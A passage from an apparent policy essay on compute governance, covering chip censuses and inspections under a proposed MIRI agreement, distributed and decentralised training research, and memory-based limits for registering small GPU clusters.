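The remaining option is to bring old chips into monitored sites, which MIRI's agreement relies on. Once it took effect, the parties would locate most existing AI chips and begin tracking them. Inspectors could start without new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes them visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. This works equally well for an A100 and a B300. The difficulty is political, because governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to sensitive sites.

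A census will also miss some chips. If it missed one per cent of 52 million H100-equivalents, the missing chips could form 52 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. Inspectors would struggle to tell how much they had missed, because outside estimates of the total are rough. Manufacturers' production and sales records would give a much better starting point, at least for Nvidia, Google and other companies willing to share them.

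Once the chips are in a monitored site, inspectors can restrict their use without modifying the chips. One proposal in the same work is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might keep its fast internal links but have an outside connection with enough bandwidth for text, though not for the much larger traffic of training. This suits old hardware well and would let owners keep selling inference. Methods such as DiLoCo have since cut the traffic that training needs, so inspectors would have to set the limit lower than seemed necessary in 2024.

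### Training spread over many sites

Monitoring large sites is a reasonable plan only if large models are trained at large sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) examines what happens if they aren't, and distinguishes two approaches that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates work across several places, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many contributors supply machines and no central body controls the run. When the paper was written, no project had fully achieved decentralised training, although some companies were aiming for it.

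One of several governance risks that Kryś and colleagues name is the spread of capabilities, because people without a data centre could pool their hardware, including gaming cards, to build strong models of their own. This would matter more if companies stopped releasing open models. Kryś and colleagues note that Prime Intellect aimed to train models at the level of OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025, but the largest public runs have so far fallen well short.

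A training run with no central operator would also be hard to stop. Governments can't recall an openly released model either, but anyone who wants to deploy one at scale still needs many specialised chips, usually in data centres that officials can find. A network whose participants coordinated directly with each other would have no such point of control. The runs to date did have one, because Covenant AI and Pluralis each operated an essential part of their own networks. A court order to either company would probably have ended its run.

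The risk closest to existing law is what Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring, in which a developer splits one large run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees its full size. Low-communication training makes this more practical. They conclude that providers would have to share customer information to detect it, and that work on such arrangements was progressing too slowly. The new remote-access rule may have the same weakness if it does not count the sites sharing a run as linked.

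Kryś and colleagues do not conclude that controls on compute have lost their purpose. Spreading a training run over more sites does not reduce the compute it needs, and large companies can quickly adopt any improvement that helps smaller ones. They suggest that export rules pay more attention to memory bandwidth and to the links inside a server. They also see benefits in pooled training, which could use private data without collecting it in one place and could prevent a few companies from controlling the technology.

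A more sceptical view is that training across sites is ordinary distributed computing by the same few owners. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told the news site Transformer that fears about oversight were overstated. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity, across all their locations, to train frontier models. Governments can follow those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know which customers rent a great deal of compute. Joining distant sites for frontier training would also need a lot of new fibre, which is hard to lay in secret.

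This argument is convincing for frontier models. It is weaker for older and consumer chips, which have more owners, who would probably aim to match a model that was at the frontier some years ago. At the rates measured so far, 10^23 FLOP will be enough for today's 10^25-FLOP abilities in two to seven years, and far more than a dozen organisations could supply that. Transformer itself warned that reinforcement learning might make training harder to follow because it needs less traffic between chips. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told the site that its effects were highly uncertain. INTELLECT-2 has since shown that outside machines can do most of the computing in such a run.

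### Remedies for small clusters

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a MIRI simulation that extrapolates from much smaller experiments, found that training above existing and proposed compute thresholds is feasible on clusters too small to need registering. In response, MIRI added a memory limit to its proposed agreement. Owners would have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount on 16 H100s, as well as any cluster faster than 16 H100-equivalents.

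The memory limit closes a gap that mainly concerned older chips. An A100 has as much memory as an H100 but only a third of its speed, so it counts as a third of an H100 under a limit on speed and as a whole one under a limit on memory. The memory limit also covers permitted chips such as the H20, which has even more memory than an H100. It makes little difference for gaming cards, because they have about as little memory as their speed would suggest.

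MIRI expects a lower limit to make secret training much more expensive and easier to detect. But law-abiding owners, such as hospitals, universities and small companies that use a few servers of older chips, would also have to register them, and inspectors would have more small sites to check. MIRI does not estimate how many sites this would add.

Rahman considers chip tracking, whistleblowing programmes, limits on unregistered hardware, and ordinary intelligence and police work the most effective remedies. Rahman expects little from capping internet bandwidth or monitoring traffic. Registries are especially useful because training over scattered machines wastes compute, so a hidden project needs more chips than an open one and is more likely to use some that a registry lists. But a registry of data-centre chips would not list gaming cards, and adding them would mean registering tens of millions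 of new cards a year.

Whistleblowing and inspections don't depend on the kind of chip. MIRI's proposed agreement would reward and protect researchers who report illegal projects. A secret network needs staff to install and repair machines at many sites, and any of them could reveal it. The United States and China could also inspect sites at random or on suspicion. MIRI concludes that such an operation would very probably be discovered, but MIRI designed the agreement, and no state has tried it. Whistleblowers would also face a much greater risk if their own government were breaking the agreement, which is the case the inspections are meant for.
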